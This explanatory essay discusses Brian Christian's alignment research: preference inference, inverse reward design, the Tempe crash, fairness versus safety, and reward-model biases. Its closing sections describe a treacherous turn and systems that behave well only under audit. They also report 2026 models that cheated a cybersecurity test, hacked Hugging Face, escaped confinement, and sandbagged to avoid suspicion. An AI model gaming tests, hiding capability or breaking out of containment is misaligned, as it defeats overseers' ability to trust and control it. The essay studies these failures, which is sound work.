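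The same man might pour away all the alcohol in his house to avoid being tempted later. That is also behaviour, and arguably better evidence of what he wants. Christian complains that researchers lack good formal models of people who arrange their lives to resist their own impulses. He described work at Twitter that gives more weight to rare but clear signals, such as a user pressing "don't show me this" or deleting the app, and looks for the patterns of use that precede them. This is better than counting clicks, but it would not help a drinker who never gives such a signal. Christian also proposes letting people inspect and correct a system's picture of their preferences. Bayesian Investor disliked this proposal, but it would at least give the drinker another way to object.

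Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of data. What a person does depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combination. At least three accounts fit the drinker's behaviour:

- He wants to drink and is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid drinking and is perfectly irrational, always choosing what he likes least.
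- He wants to stay sober, but gives in when he is tired and there is beer in the fridge.

All three accounts predict the same drinking, so watching him for longer won't show which is right. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this does not solve the problem, because absurd accounts like the first two can be about as simple as any account that fits. The realistic one has to include a long description of human weaknesses.

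The proof does not make inference hopeless. People judge one another's wishes fairly well because they share assumptions about what regret looks like and how temptation works. An engineer can build such assumptions into a machine, but has to get them from somewhere other than the record of behaviour. Some of them are moral judgements, such as the assumption that the man's resolution in the morning is more truly his own than his thirst in the evening.

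The rule for comparing clips contains an assumption of this kind. It treats mistakes as random slips that become rarer as the gap between the clips' scores widens. When the gap is one point, for example, it assumes a person will choose the lower-scoring clip 27% of the time. If most raters consistently prefer flattery to the truth, the rule will count flattery as what they want.

### Treating the reward as evidence

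In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the designer still writes a reward function, but the machine treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. The machine infers which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write that function for the situations they had in mind.

In the researchers' example, a robot has to cross ground containing lava, which its designer never considered, having seen only grass and paths. Suppose the designer subtracted one point per step and set no penalty for lava. A robot that took this scoring literally would take a shortcut through the lava. But the designer would have written the same scoring whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the missing penalty isn't evidence either way. If the robot thinks it equally likely that crossing the lava would lose no points or 100, the expected loss is 50. A detour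 of six extra steps would lose six, so the robot should go round, or stop and ask.

This kind of uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. An ordinary reinforcement learning system can't represent the possibility that its reward is wrong, so it treats a person's attempt to switch it off as an obstacle. A system that is uncertain about its goal can treat the attempt as evidence that it has made a mistake.

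The method works only if the robot can tell lava from red soil and starts with a reasonable guess about how bad unfamiliar things might be. If the guess is too pessimistic, the robot will keep stopping to ask, because the real world is full of things its designer never considered. The designer must also have written a sensible reward for the familiar cases, because the robot will treat any mistake there as good evidence.

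Human error also complicates switching a machine off. Christian imagines a driver who reaches for a drink and accidentally hits the button that disengages the autopilot. With nobody holding the wheel, the car is probably right to keep driving. To judge this, it needs a model of when people do things they don't mean to do, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it cannot get from behaviour alone. If the car assumes every press is deliberate, it will disengage the autopilot with nobody steering, but if it is too confident in its own judgement, it will ignore a driver who is trying to stop it.

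## Are today's harms and the risks of advanced AI one problem?

Christian started the book with a hunch that fairness research and technical AI safety were the same project. He told Wiblin and Harris that the idea was polarising, and that about half the people he spoke to agreed with it. Dario Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now the head of Anthropic, was an early supporter who thought the two were closely related "even at a technical level". Christian's interviewees were not a representative sample. He had little interest in interviewing people who thought advanced AI was a century away, because he wanted to tell the story of those working on the problem.

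Christian's thesis can be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, a parole formula and a language model both go wrong when their designers want one thing and specify another. This is true but covers almost everything, and Christian himself applies it to climate change, where societies pursued profits and GDP without accounting for the sea level. On the strict reading, the two kinds of failure share technical causes, so a method developed for one should help with the other. The strict reading is the one worth testing, and Amodei's remark supports it.

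### The crash in Tempe

Christian uses a car crash to link today's harms with the risks of advanced AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Christian, who had read the National Transportation Safety Board's report, says the software's label for her flickered between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" tens of times a second, and that the software recalculated her path from scratch with each change. As far as he understood, everyone on foot in the training data used proper crossings. He compares this with image recognition that fails on women of colour, because in both cases the data left out some kinds of people.

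The board's report confirms that the software discarded Herzberg's earlier movements when the label changed, but it differs from Christian's account in other ways. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The label changed several times over those seconds, not tens of times a second, and it was never "pedestrian". The report describes the trouble with jaywalkers as a design gap, since the system made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. More pictures of jaywalkers might not have helped if the rest of the software still made no allowance for them. The case is therefore less like image recognition than Christian suggests, though in both cases the developers had too narrow an idea of the people their systems would encounter.

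Christian's second lesson from the crash is that a system should detect when it is uncertain. A human driver who couldn't tell what was in the road would brake. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani found a simple way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. An engineer switches off a random part of the network, runs an image through the rest, and repeats this with the same image and different parts switched off. If all 20 runs give the label "bicycle", the answer is fairly stable. If 11 give "bicycle" and nine give "pedestrian", the car should slow down.

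The same check could stop photo software from putting an insulting label on a face it cannot classify, so the strict reading has some merit here. But the check has limits in both settings. A network can be consistently wrong and give the same wrong answer in all 20 runs. Measuring uncertainty also would not settle the dispute over COMPAS, which came from unequal base rates.

The crash also makes Christian worry about any simplified model, including an economic one, that is powerful enough to make the world fit it. If cars that cannot recognise jaywalkers kill them, people will stop jaywalking, and the faulty model will become accurate.

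Some of the failures in Tempe had nothing to do with machine learning. Uber had cut the safety staff in each car from two people to one, and the one on duty was apparently distracted. Uber had also overridden the car's built-in automatic braking because it interfered with Uber's own system.

### Power, accountability and distraction

Many ethics researchers think the focus should be on decisions like Uber's. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that the harms of AI result from the acts of the people and companies that deploy it, and called for transparency and accountability. On this view, "misalignment" is too kind a word because it suggests that a well-meaning designer failed to convey an intention to a machine, whereas a company that removes a safety driver to save money has done what it intended.

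Wiblin raised a similar objection to the climate example. He said people have long known that profit and the public interest diverge, and that the problem persists because some groups gain from it. Christian called this "totally fair" and expected similar conflicts over advanced AI. He had planned a tenth chapter on people who want different things, but the book was already about 18 months late.

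Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Trained on these choices, the model would score all three answers equally and predict an even split on every pair, although every pair splits two to one. Christian mentions a general result of this kind, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Somebody therefore has to decide whose preferences count, even if models get better at inferring what people prefer.

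Another complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. An essay in Undark argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than dealing with the harm they already cause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

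*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Seeing the headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms.

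This is good evidence that worrying about one danger of AI doesn't make people worry less about the others. But reading a headline takes only a moment, and the complaint is mostly about institutions, whose research budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

Today's harms and the risks of advanced AI can also be connected without a common technical cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now may make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a country flooded with false information might handle a pandemic badly. This argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI, and it gives people who care only about humanity's survival a reason to care about today's systems.

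Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the division into two camps is misleading because it combines at least four separate questions: how capable the systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Someone who studies how face recognition will affect political freedom over 50 years is working on a present technology and a distant effect, and so fits neither camp.

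### Bias in the tools of alignment

Christian's later research is better evidence for the strict reading. From 2023 to 2026 he was a doctoral researcher at Oxford, where he wrote the thesis *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*. He is now a research fellow at CHAI. Much of his work concerns reward models, described on his University of Oxford profile as "promising, but incomplete".

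In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top 20 of a public leaderboard. The researchers had each model score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as a unit. Reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000. Because they scored every token, the researchers didn't have to guess in advance where a bias might be.

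One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" ranked second from last, just below "jihadists".

The researchers then compared the models with people, using the website EloEverything, where visitors see two things and choose the one they rank higher. The human ranking came from about 1.8 million such choices by 12,515 users. On average, the models put a pair of items in the same order as the human ranking about 65% of the time, and agreed with one another about 78% of the time. Among more than 7,000 items, people ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

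The website's users are not a representative sample, and scoring a single word without context is strange, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation. Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training meant to make chatbots harmless. Raters reject hateful answers, which often name minorities, so a reward model may learn to penalise the name along with the hatred. A search for slightly longer answers supports this. In one model, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. That model seems to have learned to avoid the subject, because if it had learned hostility to Jews, it would have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question.

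If that explanation is right, an attempt to make AI safer produced a bias against minorities, and the kind of audit fairness researchers carry out revealed it. Separate teams working on "safety" and "fairness" could easily have missed the connection. The study did not test whether chatbots trained with these reward models also avoid mentioning the groups.

Reward models also inherit values from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

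The researchers traced the difference to the language models with some neat mathematics. In theory, training a language model with a reward changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^reward / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the reward is on a suitable scale. The formula also works backwards, giving the reward that would turn any language model into any other. Up to a constant, that reward is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Suppose Gemma answers "love" 40% of the time and "freedom" 10%, while Llama answers "love" 20% and "freedom" 40%. The logarithms are about −0.7 for "love" and 1.4 for "freedom", so turning Gemma into Llama would require a reward that favours "freedom" by about 2.1 points.

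Very rare words can get very high scores this way, so the researchers weighted each score by the word's average probability in the two models. When they compared the real models, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" ranked lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

More human judgements reduce this inheritance but don't reliably remove it. When the team trained its own reward models on identical data, it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models, trained by a different method, remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons. A developer who chooses a base model for its performance is therefore also choosing some of its values, much as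 a company that used word embeddings also took on the stereotypes in their training text.

### Would a far more capable system fail differently?

A reward model gives an answer the same score whether or not researchers are studying the model. Some safety researchers doubt that a very capable agent with goals of its own would be as consistent. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system hides how capable it is until nobody can interfere with it. ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors because the software had no way of behaving better during an audit. If a system can recognise an audit and has a reason to pass it, a clean result is much weaker evidence. Fairness research is best at measuring past behaviour, so this problem seems to me the wrong place to look for a method that the two fields share.

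Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold a version of this view. As Wiblin summarised it, they expect AI capabilities to increase very rapidly and think current methods cannot be made safe as systems become much more powerful. Christian shared none of these views. He expected progress to be gradual and come from familiar machine learning, which would give researchers time to learn from smaller failures. But he thought MIRI, which then had 20 or 30 staff, was too small, and said he would rest easier if several hundred people were working on the possibility that he was wrong.

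Christian worried less about deception than about what he called "bullshit". A liar needs to know the truth and have an idea of what the listener believes, while a bullshitter produces whatever works. His example was an OpenAI robot that had to move an object to a certain point. It moved the object to a place that looked right only from the camera's angle, because nobody had given it examples that distinguished looking right from being right. He expected "a long slog" through such failures before deception became a concern, though he thought it eventually would.

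### How his 2021 outlook has fared

Christian correctly expected advanced AI to combine large language models with reinforcement learning, as today's leading systems do. He also believed that researchers were capable of aligning the systems of the day, a view that is harder to defend in 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models used at least three previously unknown security flaws. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident.

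Christian has also written about the incident, in a piece whose title names the test's "binary performance metric" as an unexamined cause. A binary metric records only success or failure, so honest partial progress gets no credit. If that diagnosis is right, the break-in and the bicycle that rode in circles both resulted from bad metrics, which supports his view that old and new failures are related. The simulated bicycle could not harm anyone, but a system today may cause harm by exploiting a bad metric before its developer discovers the problem.

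Deception has also appeared sooner than "a long slog" suggests. The model that submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious was hiding what it had done. This goes beyond bullshit because it involved guessing what an observer would believe.

The incident also shows a gap in one of Christian's reassurances. In 2021 he took some comfort from OpenAI's ability to cut off anyone who misused GPT-3. In the Hugging Face incident there was no customer to cut off, because OpenAI was running its own tests on the models. Christian also said his view would change if someone could match GPT-3 cheaply on a laptop. Small models that outperform GPT-3 have run on laptops for several years, and no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Open models can also help defenders. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI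 interdependence*, notes that a Chinese one did so in this case.

Christian's main doubt in 2021 was whether companies would keep paying for safety once they had products to sell. The Hugging Face incident resolves that doubt only in part. OpenAI was still testing its models' hacking skills in 2026, and the company itself announced the break-in. But companies also have commercial reasons to run cybersecurity tests, because the tests measure how capable a model is. And as Toner describes, the models escaped their confinement during that testing, so OpenAI had not spent enough on containing them.
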